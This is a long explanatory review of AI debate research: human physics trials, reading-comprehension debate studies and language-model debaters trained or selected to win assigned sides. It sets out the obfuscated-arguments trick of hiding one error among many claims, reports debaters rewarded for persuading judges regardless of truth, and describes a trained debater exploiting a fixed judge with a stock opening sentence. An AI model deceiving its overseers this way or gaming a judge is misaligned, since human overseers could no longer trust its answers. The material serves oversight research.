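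To know which part to attack, the honest debater has to predict what the opponent's copies will say. Barnes and colleagues assume that it can, because in the AI version both debaters are copies of one model. A reader objected in the comments that two copies defending different answers might each spend their effort on their own case. The researchers suggested that the debaters also share their internal computations. Training is also difficult because a dishonest debater would benefit if its copies agreed with each other but stayed unpredictable to the opponent, which is also a copy. Barnes and colleagues suspect that the resulting game has no equilibrium.

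People can't be saved and copied, so the human version relied on good faith. If an answer to a cross-examination question surprised the other debater, the two went back to the earlier statement, settled its meaning, and restarted the debate from there. The person assigned to deceive the judge therefore had to be open with the opponent about what they meant.

### Telling the judge that one debater is honest

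In the rules, Barnes and colleagues told judges that both debaters were trying hard to convince them, and that exactly one was trying to be helpful and make true claims. Elsewhere, they made the weaker assumption that *at least* one debater is perfectly honest. This was meant to make judging easier, because a judge who believes it can look for evidence of a single lie instead of weighing two whole arguments, and can accept anything the debaters agree on.

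The instruction was true in the trials because the experimenters had assigned the sides. If the debaters chose their own answers, both might tell the truth, as in the honest equilibrium, which would make "exactly one" false but "at least one" still true. If both lied, both wordings would be false, and the judge might accept a falsehood because both debaters had endorsed it.

Barnes and colleagues argue that a judge's mistakes in debates between two liars don't change which strategy is best. If an honest debater beats every kind of liar more than half the time, optimal players will still tell the truth, even if the judge is very bad at comparing two lies.

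But a model early in training is far from optimal. Suppose one debater makes two false claims and the other makes nine. A judge looking for a perfectly honest debater catches both, and may have no consistent reason to prefer the one who made two. Barnes and colleagues worried that training would then give no reward for becoming somewhat less dishonest, which might make it hard for a model to learn honest strategies that win. A commenter suggested that the debater who lies more often will usually get caught first, so the reward may still favor the more honest one. That depends on whether judges punish lies about irrelevant things. The trials couldn't test this because they involved no model training.

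### Harder opponents

By August 2020, the team wanted stronger dishonest debaters, so Barnes publicly asked for volunteers who were good at physics, argument and deception, and who believed that some dishonest strategy ought to win. They would face trained honest debaters, whom OpenAI offered to pay $30 an hour. Judges would get five minutes for the final round. The experimenters still decided which debater was honest, but the volunteers would have chosen to play the dishonest side. This partly addresses Irving and Askell's worry about experts who can only tell the truth.

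*Debate update*, which Barnes and Christiano published in December 2020, describes how the team selected judges by then. A judge had to answer all five questions correctly on a test of critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics question wrong. The rules had also changed, so that a debater had to give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate went next. Finding the opponent's mistake wins the game, so an honest debater who knows where to look more than recovers those points, while a dishonest debater who keeps steering through a sound argument loses points each time without finding a mistake.

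Another change discouraged debaters from exaggerating probabilities. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, the honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest one might say 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever turns out closer, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored debaters with a rule that heavily penalises overconfidence when the claim turns out false, and had them maximise their expected score instead of their chance of winning.

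### Obfuscated arguments

These rules all assume that the honest debater can find the mistake. Barnes had already met a case where she couldn't in 2019, while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water further. She was confident that, without friction, both squirt equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But as the dishonest debater, she could use Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe squirts further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't say where.

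Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater builds a long argument that contains a fatal error, and neither debater knows where the error is. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound. Checking a step rarely helps the judge tell the two arguments apart, because almost all the steps in the flawed argument are right too.

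Their formal example shows how an error can get lost among many claims. Let *F* be the false conclusion, and let *A* be a statement that seems about equally likely to be true or false. The dishonest debater claims that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. If *A* is false, the first claim is wrong. If *A* is true, the second is wrong, because *F* is false. So exactly one of the two claims is wrong, but nobody knows which. The dishonest debater can split each claim again in a similar way, giving four claims with exactly one error. After *n* rounds of splitting, there are 2ⁿ claims and still only one error. With ten rounds, an honest debater who guesses at every branch will find the error about once in a thousand debates. Paying to choose the branch doesn't help a debater who doesn't know which one to choose.

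The judge can't reliably spot such arguments by their length, because the honest arguments the team wrote out for its physics problems were long too. Two of them reached about 30 claims each with less than half the argument expanded. To favour the honest side on the smallest claims, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. An honest debater could also try to argue that the opponent's approach looks suspicious. An expert may well see this, but may be relying on a feeling, built up over many physics problems, that one approach is messy and another is clean, which the judge can't check.

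As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, debaters could use the trick on every physics question the two had studied. They concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is short enough that a random search would find an error, or robust enough that a few errors wouldn't overturn it. This is a severe restriction, because if there is time to check that many steps, the debaters could write out the whole argument and have every step checked.

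The argument that the trick can work is stronger than the evidence for how often it does. Barnes told Filan that the team had come up with a number of these arguments and looked them over, but hadn't robustly shown by experiment that debaters could win with them. She still expected debate to be significantly less powerful than the team had hoped.

Letting debaters choose their answers wouldn't remove the problem of obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano's method for constructing one starts with "an answer you need to defend, that may or may not be true", and it works the same way whether an experimenter assigned that answer or the debater chose it.

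## How did debates over reading-comprehension questions come to use two fixed answers?

The two fixed answers came from a multiple-choice test. In 2022, a group based mainly at New York University published the first of several debate experiments built on reading-comprehension questions that had one right answer and three wrong ones. For each question, the group kept the right answer and one wrong one, and gave each side one to defend. OpenAI had tried debates about a hidden text in 2019 but preferred physics, where the team struggled to find questions with one clearly right answer. The reading test, by contrast, came with thousands of questions that other people had already checked.

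### The test

Pang, Parrish and colleagues created the test *QuALITY* (2021) to find out whether language models could understand long documents. They hired 22 writers, most with degrees or work experience in literature or teaching, to read texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words and write questions with four possible answers. Most of the texts were science fiction stories. The test has 6,737 questions.

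Every question went through two checks. In one, at least three people read the whole text and answered with no time limit. They also marked whether the question was clear, how much of the text a reader would need to answer it, and which wrong option was the most tempting, or the best "distractor". In the other check, five people had 45 seconds per question, which is enough to skim or search for a keyword but not to read a story. The questions that most of them got wrong went into a hard subset of 3,360. When new readers answered a sample of questions with no time limit, their majority vote was right on 89.1% of the hard ones.

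Pang and colleagues asked about distractors, the wrong answer choices, only to give the question writers feedback. Debate researchers later used the responses to choose which wrong answer a debater would defend.

Questions in the hard subset are hard to answer quickly, but the answer may still be in a small part of the text. The untimed readers thought only about a quarter of the hard questions needed a third of the text or more. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark that reused 202 QuALITY questions, reports that extracting a few paragraphs is enough to solve most of them, and that some had annotation errors. This matters for debate because Irving and Askell wanted questions where the full argument for the true answer is too long to fit in the debate. If one paragraph settles a question, the honest debater can quote it.

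### From four options to two sides

Turning one of these questions into a debate takes five steps.

1. The experimenters keep the right answer and pick one of the three wrong ones.
2. They assign each answer to a debater.
3. The debaters read the whole text. The judge sees none of it, or gets only a short look.
4. The debaters argue for their answers and can show the judge exact quotes from the text.
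5. The judge decides which of the two answers is right.

The experimenter now makes all three decisions that the 2018 game left to the debaters. The experimenter takes the candidate answers from the dataset and assigns each debater a different one to defend. There is no need for a separate precommitment rule, because neither debater has another answer to switch to.

In the digit game, the liar could try all nine false digits and keep whichever worked best. In the reading-comprehension debates, the people who checked the questions chose the liar's answer by marking the most tempting wrong option. That is much better than picking a wrong option at random, but the wrong answer that most tempts someone who has just read the story isn't necessarily the one that would most easily convince someone who hasn't.

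Hiding the text from the judge stands in for a real gap in ability. *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains that it is difficult to find repeatable tests in which experts know the answer and non-experts don't, and that a long story creates such a gap between any two people when only one of them has read it. But the gap is artificial, because the judge could close it by reading for half an hour. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) called for a harder benchmark on which smart, careful judges with plenty of resources would still need the debaters.

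### One argument for each side

In the first of these studies, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) wanted to collect arguments for both a right and a wrong answer so that a model could learn to write such pairs. They first tested whether the arguments helped people answer the questions.

The researchers kept a question only if one of its wrong options was tempting enough. Either at least three of the five people given only 45 seconds had chosen it, or more than half of the untimed readers had called it the best distractor. Fourteen professional writers then read the texts and argued for the options they were assigned, in at most 500 characters, with one to three quotes. The writers weren't told which option was correct until after the judging, though they could often have worked it out from the text.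 Each time a judge chose their option, writers earned 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong options are harder to defend.

The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers. They had 90 seconds to read and search the text before choosing between the two answers. Some judges saw only the text, some also saw both sides' quotes, and some saw the arguments as well. Three workers judged each question in each condition. The table shows their accuracy, split by how the wrong answer had qualified.

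| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Text only | Text and quotes | Text, quotes and arguments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both groups of readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Only those with 45 seconds | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Only those with no time limit | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

In every row, the quotes helped and the written arguments added nothing. The study's title is therefore a little too negative about debate. Players in the 2018 digit game only chose which evidence to reveal, and the judges in this study also did better when two opposing sides chose evidence for them.

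It isn't clear how closely the judges read the arguments. Judges who had them took a median of 57 seconds per question, against 54 for those who had only the text and quotes. Two full-length arguments come to well over 150 words, so the judges must have skimmed them or spent less time on everything else. In a survey of 91 workers, nearly a quarter said they distrusted the arguments and ignored them. Workers who said they read the arguments were no more accurate than those who ignored them.

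Judges were also swayed by features that had little to do with whether an answer was correct. Each extra ten words of argument made them about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, and each extra quote made them about four points more likely. Parrish and colleagues suspected the format was at fault, because the two writers worked independently and could not point out flaws in each other's arguments.

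### Adding a reply

Later in 2022, the same group tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022). They reused the questions and arguments from the first study and hired professional writers to attack the arguments. Each writer saw both arguments and replied to one, again for a bonus if judges chose the answer the reply favoured.

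One question is about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The right answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer has bounty hunters in place of the masters. The argument for the wrong answer is that the masters are probably bounty hunters, since bounty hunters want their captives unharmed. It includes a quote from the ship about how displeased its masters would be if the passengers arrived damaged. The reply is that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and it includes a line in which the ship explains that its masters want to question and examine the passengers.

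The dishonest debater had to defend a fixed answer that mentioned bounty hunters, a detail with no support in the story. If it had been free to write its own false answer, it would probably have left them out.

This time the judges were freelancers. The experimenters began with 32 and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. The judges had up to five minutes for each judgment and could search the text. They answered once after the opening arguments and again after the replies, and they could also abstain. At first the payments made it worth answering if a judge was at least 60% sure. Many judges were overconfident, so the experimenters raised the threshold to 75%. The table shows the judges' second answers.

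| Payment favours answering if | What judges saw besides the text | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% sure | Quotes | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% sure | Quotes and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% sure | Quotes | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% sure | Quotes and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no statistically significant difference to accuracy in either case, and adding replies didn't fix this. At the lower threshold, judges who saw arguments were right 72.8% of the time before the replies and 72.2% after. At the higher threshold, their accuracy rose by about four percentage points, but accuracy also rose by about three points among judges who saw only quotes.

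Poor writing doesn't seem to explain this. Team members who reread a sample rated the arguments and replies above 7 out of 10 on average, and judged that 85% to 90% of the replies clearly answered the argument they were attacking. They did find a problem with the questions. While some had one right answer and one plainly false one, others were about interpretation, such as the mood of a story. Both answers to those were defensible, so the writer assigned the "wrong" one hardly had to lie.

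### Skilled debaters and no fixed end

The third study, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), took its questions from the same source but changed nearly everything else. Its 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates on the New York University debate team and six members of the research team. The study used only science fiction stories, and only hard questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly and that needed more than a sentence or two of context. The wrong answer was the one that untimed readers had most often called the best distractor.

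Michael and colleagues say they departed from the 2018 proposal by assigning the answers. They did this so that every debate would set the right answer against a wrong one, which helped them test whether a judge who can't read the source can find the truth from a debate.

Both debaters wrote opening statements at the same time, and then took turns. Each statement could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of exact quotes, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were genuine. The judge never saw the rest of the story, but could ask questions, and after every round gave a probability for each answer. The judge also decided when to stop. A judge who gave the right answer a final probability *p*, after choosing to continue *t* times, received a score of

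log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*.

The best possible score is zero. A judge who stops immediately at 50% gets −1. A judge who is 90% sure scores about −0.15 if right and −3.3 if wrong, so the scoring rule penalizes false confidence heavily. The small penalty for each extra round gives judges a reason to stop once they are no longer learning much from the debate. Debaters received no such penalty, because one who expected to lose might otherwise have tried to lose quickly.

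The judge's task also differed from the 2018 proposal, in which Irving and colleagues wanted judges to punish a debater caught misleading them. Michael and colleagues asked judges only to decide which answer the question writer had marked as correct, partly because honest debaters sometimes misread the story. In at least one debate, the honest debater lied because it seemed likely to help. Assigning a debater the right answer therefore doesn't ensure that everything the debater says is true.

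### An adviser who is wrong half the time

To find out what the second debater contributed, Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy. In consultancy, a single consultant who has read the story argues for one of the two answers, while the judge asks questions and decides when to stop. The experimenters assigned the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. They also doubled the consultant's length limits so that a round could contain as much text and as many quotes as a round of debate.

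Consultancy represents a pessimistic version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate or rank a model's outputs and the model learns to produce outputs they prefer. If people can't tell true answers from false ones, this method teaches the model to sound right even when it is wrong. In the experiment, the consultant who must defend a wrong answer plays the part of such a model.

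Michael and colleagues chose the 50% rate to make the comparison fair, since a judge who knows nothing then has an even chance of being right in both formats. They acknowledge that a model trained on human feedback might be right more than half the time.

The rate affects the result a good deal. Dishonest human consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time, so accuracy was 60% when the consultant was lying. Overall accuracy was 74%. If the assignments split evenly, accuracy with honest consultants must have been about 88%. Now suppose that a consultant defends the right answer with probability *h*. If judges behaved in the same way, their accuracy would be

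0.60 + 0.28*h*.

This gives 74% when *h* is one half and, when *h* is about 0.86, 84%, which is the accuracy judges achieved with debate. It is only a rough guide, because judges would probably trust a more reliable consultant more, but it shows that some of debate's advantage depends on how often the experimenter makes the consultant lie. *Open consultancy* describes a later variant in which the consultant picks the answer.

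### What happened with people

Human judges in all four conditions reached these results.

| Who argued | Format | Sessions | Average rounds | Judge accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | Debate | 154 | 2.7 | 84% |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 4.0 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 3.8 | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 4.2 | 80% |

With people arguing, debate beat consultancy by ten points. If the two formats were equally good, a difference this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time, so the evidence is reasonable but not overwhelming. The result narrowly held up when Michael and colleagues allowed for differences between judges. However, they began collecting debates in February 2023 and introduced consultancy only in June, by which time the participants had changed somewhat and many had more experience.

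Human debates were also shorter, and their judges were less likely to be confidently wrong. Human debate was the only condition in which the average judge scored better than −1, the score for stopping at 50% without hearing any arguments. Judges in human consultancy picked the right answer nearly three times out of four, but their average score was −1.24.

One published transcript shows how an opponent can help the judge. In the story, a Russian spy called Pashkov sells small arms to Cuban agents. The right answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong answer is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that his side favours any disturbance close to the United States. The honest debater quoted a later scene in which the Cubans complain that "a fat little Russian" has framed them, and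 another in which Pashkov plants their invoice in a stolen car. The judge at one point put 70% on the wrong answer but finished at 99% on the right one, after noticing that the honest debater's evidence came later in the story and that the opponent hadn't contested it. In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant used Pashkov's remark to the Cubans to support the wrong answer, and the judge failed to find the right one. Michael and colleagues picked this example for the contrast, so it isn't typical.

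Michael and colleagues also looked at why judges made mistakes. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge couldn't get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in a quarter of them the judge had stopped after one round. These percentages come from only about 25 wrong verdicts in each format. The researchers argue that better consultants would hide evidence more successfully, while better debaters would make fewer of these mistakes, though they concede that the dishonest debater would improve too.

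Some of the remaining errors came from the fixed answers. After each debate, the debaters rated whether the official answer was correct. They called it evenly disputable 10% of the time and leaned towards calling it wrong another 3%. From these ratings, Michael and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would be right only about 92.5% of the time. The "honest" debater therefore occasionally had to defend an answer that seemed false to someone who had read the whole story.

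### What happened with GPT-4

GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, argued in the other two conditions. It received the full story, an assigned answer and an instruction never to concede. Debate gave no advantage over consultancy: judges were correct 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy.

The model was bad at deceiving judges. When it was a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time if it defended the right one. Judges could catch its clumsy lies, but when they caught none, they could still suspect they had missed one. They found that asking for a summary of the whole story could make the model reveal the answer it was supposed to argue against. The model was also a weak debater, and more than a third of the material it quoted in debates repeated its earlier quotes.

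Michael and colleagues interpret the two sets of results as a trend. When skilled people took GPT-4's place, judges' accuracy rose in debate and fell in consultancy, as one would hope if debate is to work for more capable systems. But the comparison covers only two kinds of debater, and they differ in more than skill. Developers had trained GPT-4 to be helpful and honest, and Michael and colleagues accept that this may explain some of its weakness as a dishonest consultant. With later models, debate has sometimes had the advantage over consultancy that it lacked with GPT-4. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, human judges assessing claims about COVID-19 and climate change did 4% to 10% better with two opposing AI advisers than with one.

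### Why the earlier studies found nothing

Michael and colleagues point to three differences between their debates and the two earlier studies. The earlier debates ended after one reply at most, so nobody had to keep defending a position under attack. In the 2023 debates, another round was always possible, so a debater who lied might have to defend the lie. Judges could also ask the debaters questions. And they had to rely on the debaters because they saw only quotes from the story, whereas judges in the earlier studies could search the text and ignore the arguments.

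Each of these explanations is plausible, but Michael and colleagues changed all three things at once and also used more skilled debaters, so their results can't show which change mattered. The comparisons also differed. The two earlier studies compared quotes plus arguments with quotes alone, while the 2023 study compared two opposing debaters with a single consultant and had no condition showing judges both sides' quotes without the arguments. Quotes from opposing sides may have provided much of the benefit there too, in which case the findings don't conflict.

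Later evidence from models casts some doubt on the importance of having to defend a position under attack. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates, even though debaters with a single turn can't rebut each other. The result may not hold for skilled human debaters, whom Michael and colleagues didn't test in one-round debates.

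## How were language models made to argue assigned sides?

Researchers wrote an assigned answer into each model's prompt, then kept or rewarded the arguments that made a judge more confident in that answer. Usually two copies of the same model debated, one arguing for the right answer and the other for the wrong one. Three sets of experiments on models from 2023 and 2024 worked this way. All three used questions from QuALITY and hid the story from the judge, as Michael and colleagues had done with human debaters.

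### An agenda built on assigned answers

The first of these experiments was based on a draft research agenda by Sam Bowman and Tamera Lanham for New York University and Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) quotes the agenda's list of defining features, the first of which is that two debaters, generally two copies of a language model, try to persuade a judge to choose "their assigned answer to a question with two possible answers".

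The agenda keeps self-play from the 2018 proposal but differs from it in four other ways.

| | 2018 proposal | Bowman and Lanham's agenda |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers | Each debater states its own, and both may state the same one | The question has two possible answers, and each debater must defend one |
| What the judge evaluates | One path through the tree of possible arguments | The entire argument, in one transcript |
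| Who judges | A person, or a model trained to predict human verdicts | A judge with extensive practice on questions whose answers the experimenters know |
| If neither side makes its case | The judge still picks a winner | The debate can end undecided |

Bowman and Lanham also left out formal rules of argument, such as the recursive rounds that Barnes and colleagues developed for the physics trials. They expected the debaters to learn what convinces the judge, and the judge to learn which ways of arguing lead to correct verdicts.

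Having the judge evaluate the whole argument makes the process less brittle, but it limits the questions debate can settle. In the 2018 example about counting primes, the judge tests a single number and relies on the debaters for everything else. Under the new agenda, the judge would need a convincing argument for the whole count. In a December 2023 talk, Bowman acknowledged that the method fails if even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge. He said that the 2018 proposal is meant for such cases, but that researchers would need to solve some open theoretical problems before implementing it.

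Letting the judge end undecided is a response to obfuscated arguments. A judge may think debater A argued much better and still answer 50–50 because A hasn't proved its answer. A dishonest debater then gains little from a long argument that nobody can refute, but an honest debater also gains little from an equally long argument.

### What the first debaters were rewarded for

Radhakrishnan wanted to know whether models at the level of Claude 2, Anthropic's mid-2023 model, were good enough for research on debate. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models didn't engage with their opponents and couldn't stay coherent over several rounds. He therefore had each debater write one argument without seeing the other's, though it could still try to answer the objections it expected.

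Radhakrishnan began without training the models. He mainly hoped to avoid a model refusing to argue for the wrong answer or arguing for it in an obviously confused way. He reports that these trials gave basically the results he wanted, though he doesn't say how often a model refused.

He then trained the debater by reinforcement learning, in which a model becomes more likely to repeat actions that earn a high numerical reward. Each round of training went as follows.

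1. The model received two prompts about the same question, one for each answer, and wrote an argument for each.
2. Software compared every quote with the story and marked it as verified or unverified. The experimenters told the judge to trust only verified quotes.
3. The judge, also a version of Claude 2, read the question and both arguments and gave a score to each answer, *ℓ*_A and *ℓ*_B.
4. The argument for A earned *ℓ*_A − *ℓ*_B, and the argument for B earned *ℓ*_B − *ℓ*_A.

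The difference between the scores depends only on the judge's confidence. If the judge gives A a probability of *p*, then

*ℓ*_A − *ℓ*_B = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

A judge who is 75% sure of A therefore gives the argument for A a reward of about 1.1 and the argument for B about −1.1. At 50%, both get zero. (Radhakrishnan at first added a second reward from a model that scores the general quality of a text, but later found it unnecessary.)

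This formula doesn't include the correct answer, so if a false argument persuades the judge, training makes the model more likely to write similar ones. The model also spends half of its training defending wrong answers, which is the practice in deception that Irving and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

In further runs, the experimenters trained the judge alongside the debater, this time using the answer key to teach the judge to predict the right answer from the two arguments. They also trained a "blind" judge on the same questions without showing it any arguments. The table shows how both judges did on 500 questions held back from training.

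| Training steps | Judge who reads the arguments | Blind judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The blind judge saw only the question and the two answers and was still right about two-thirds of the time, so a coin flip is too low a baseline. Judging with the arguments was more accurate than blind judging by about 6 percentage points before training and 11 afterwards.

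The debaters improved too. Bowman puts their gain at about 100 points of Elo, a rating system from chess, which means the trained debater should beat the untrained one about 64% of the time when each is equally likely to be assigned the right answer. But stronger debaters didn't clearly make the judge more accurate, which Radhakrishnan thought probably reflected the limits of the models of the time. The accuracy figures in the table average over the same range of debaters at every step, so the rise comes from training the judge.

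Training the debater against a fixed judge also taught it to begin its arguments for wrong answers with a stock sentence, which said that the other answer might look correct at first glance but that a closer look supported this one. The judge favoured arguments with this sentence regardless of the story's content. The problem went away once the judge was trained in parallel with the debater, presumably because a judge with access to the answer key can learn that the sentence usually accompanies a wrong answer.

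The quote check was also an imperfect guide to the truth. In one published debate, the question is where a man called Dan takes Blote, who wants a time machine. The right answer is a prison, and the wrong one is a time machine factory. The debater for the factory quoted Dan saying that a company called Time, Incorporated makes the machines, and Blote saying on arrival that this must be the assembly area. Those quotes are genuine, but Dan is misleading Blote. The debater for the prison quoted the passage in which they pass through a barred door, and the software marked it as unverified. The check could reject a quote for a harmless copying error, so the judge may have had instructions to distrust the best evidence for the right answer.

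### Giving two copies opposite answers

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, let the debaters respond to each other and added human judges. For their main debaters, they used existing models without further training and selected the most persuasive of many attempts. Their main results come from debates between two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

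1. Both copies read the story and receive nearly identical prompts, which explain the game and give each copy its assigned answer.
2. Each copy writes 16 candidate arguments of about 100 words, with private notes that no other player sees.
3. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which hasn't read the story, looks at each candidate beside a placeholder in which the opponent just says that its own answer is best. The candidate that gives the assigned answer the highest probability goes into the debate.
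4. Both debaters' arguments appear at the same time. Each debater then reads the other's and prepares the next, for three rounds.
5. The judge reads the transcript and picks an answer.

Step 3 is best-of-N selection, with *N* = 16. It serves the same purpose as reward in training, because it keeps only arguments that make a judge-like reader more confident in the assigned answer. Like Radhakrishnan's reward, it does this whether or not that answer is true.

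Khan and colleagues advise against telling the dishonest debater that its answer is wrong and suggesting deceptive tactics. Models of the time were more likely to give up if they were told their answer was wrong. Different instructions might also make the debaters' styles differ, which could help the judge guess who was lying. On a question with no answer key, nobody would know which debater should get which prompt.

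When Khan and colleagues compared two different models, they ran every question twice, switching the models' sides the second time, because some answers are easier to defend than others. They also showed each finished transcript to the model judges twice, with the labels A and B swapped, because those judges favoured certain positions. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict after this swap and was still more than 98% confident.

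A second method for making debaters more persuasive was critique and refinement. A critic that had read the story suggested improvements to an argument, and the debater rewrote it. This helped less than best-of-N selection and made debaters on the wrong side more likely to concede.

### When a model gives up its side

A model may not defend the answer its prompt assigns. Khan and colleagues found that debaters and consultants often conceded when they had to argue for the wrong answer. The researchers attribute this to the training companies use to make their models helpful and honest.

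The problem was worse on other tests, such as MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. A convincing proof of a false answer is hard to write, and a model that slipped an error into its reasoning to reach a false answer would often admit it. Rewording the prompts didn't fix this. Arguing for a wrong answer was easier with long stories, because a debater can usually find a quote that supports a tempting wrong answer. Khan and colleagues therefore used the wrong option that readers had called the best distractor.

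Even with the stories, rewording part of the consultant's prompt caused concessions on an additional 3% of the questions. During critique and refinement, a critic might ask for evidence that didn't exist, and a debater on the wrong side would then concede. Khan and colleagues reduced these concessions by repeating the assigned answer in the request to rewrite, telling the debater not to concede, and letting it ignore any criticism that would weaken its case. Claude 2.1 occasionally refused on ethical grounds to rewrite an argument, and in those cases they used the original version.

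Concessions make debate look better than it is. If the dishonest debater always concedes, the judge is right every time, but only because the model admitted what it already believed, so the debate doesn't test whether the judge could detect a lie. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend optimizing debaters for their win rate across both sides instead of for judge accuracy. A debater that concedes whenever it is assigned the wrong answer loses all of those debates, so an opponent that argues seriously for both sides will beat it overall.

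### How much the judges gained

The main results compare debate with consultancy and with a judge who sees only the question and the two answers.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% when it could read the story, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between guessing and reading. The human figures for debate and consultancy come from 953 verdicts by 21 judges on 47 questions. The 60% accuracy for people without help comes from a separate experiment on 24 questions. For judges who only read finished transcripts, a gap this large between debate and consultancy would appear about once in a thousand experiments if the two formats were equally good. Judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who couldn't.

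When two copies of one model argue opposite sides, the judge's accuracy is also the rate at which the truth wins. This rate is *p* in the payoff table for the 2018 game, and it must be above one half for a debater free to choose its answer to do better by telling the truth. Here *p* averages 0.76 with a model as judge and 0.88 with people. As in the digit game, the averages don't show the questions on which the lie usually wins, and here they cover only one false answer per question.

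Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament among 20 debaters, which they made from four models by varying the amount of selection and critique. More persuasive debaters won more often, almost by definition, but they also gained more from having the right answer. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

The truth might have won only because these models were reluctant to lie. Khan and colleagues accept that their models' tendency towards honesty limits the result, and say it is unclear how debate would work with deceptive models. Some evidence suggests that reluctance isn't the whole explanation. Best-of-N selection discards weak arguments, and the candidate arguments for the wrong answer varied more in quality, so selection should help the dishonest debater catch up. It did help the wrong side more in consultancy,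 but in debate the honest debater's advantage grew. However, selection can only choose among arguments that the model is willing to write, so it can't show how well a model without this reluctance would lie.

The honest debaters were often weak too. Khan and colleagues examined every case in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 67% of the misjudged debates, the honest debater chose its quotes badly, and in 26% it didn't properly answer its opponent. In 74% of the misjudged consultancies, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Michael and colleagues had found a similar pattern with human debaters.

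Much of the benefit depended on the quotes. When Khan and colleagues removed them, model judges became less accurate, since a dishonest debater could invent a story that supported its answer. The judges did better with only the quotes than with both quotes and arguments. Parrish and colleagues had also found that quotes helped human judges and that adding written arguments didn't help them further. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because they are easier for people to follow and closer to how people use language models.

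The benefit also depended on hiding the story from the judge. In earlier trials, the same team had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten ordinary tests, where debaters and judge had the same information. Debate did worse than simply asking the model on nine of the ten. A weaker judge, Claude 2, didn't benefit from hearing GPT-4 debaters either. Khan and colleagues suspected that it was too poor at weighing arguments, and suggested trying again with later models.

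### Training a model to win from either side

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters and found that judges became more accurate. Radhakrishnan's earlier training of debaters had not clearly improved accuracy, and Khan and colleagues had found an improvement without training their main debaters. Arnesen and colleagues used Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, and had two copies of it debate, with two turns each.

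Arnesen and colleagues' prompt states the assigned answer three times and tells the debater to persuade the judge that it is correct. It also states that the question has one correct answer, but not which debater has it. Before training the model to win, Arnesen and colleagues trained it to imitate speeches by the human debaters in Michael and colleagues' study and the GPT-4-Turbo debaters in Khan and colleagues' study. The model therefore learned first from debaters who argued in earnest for whichever side they had. Arnesen and colleagues do not report the number of concessions or refusals.

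Arnesen and colleagues first had to improve the judge, because an ordinary GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time. They trained it on the earlier studies' human verdicts, about 10% of which were wrong, until its stated confidence roughly matched how often it was right.

They then trained the debater on pairs of its own speeches, in five steps.

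1. They pick a question and one side of it to train.
2. The debater on that side writes two different opening speeches, and its opponent writes one.
3. Each opening starts its own version of the debate, in which the debater again writes two speeches. This makes four complete debates.
4. The judge reads all four. A closing speech scores the judge's confidence in the debater's answer at the end of its debate, and an opening speech scores the average of its two debates.
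5. The model learns to prefer the better speech in each of the three pairs.

Ordinary preference training would record only which speech in a pair was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If two speeches score *r*₀ and *r*₁, the model should come to prefer the first with probability

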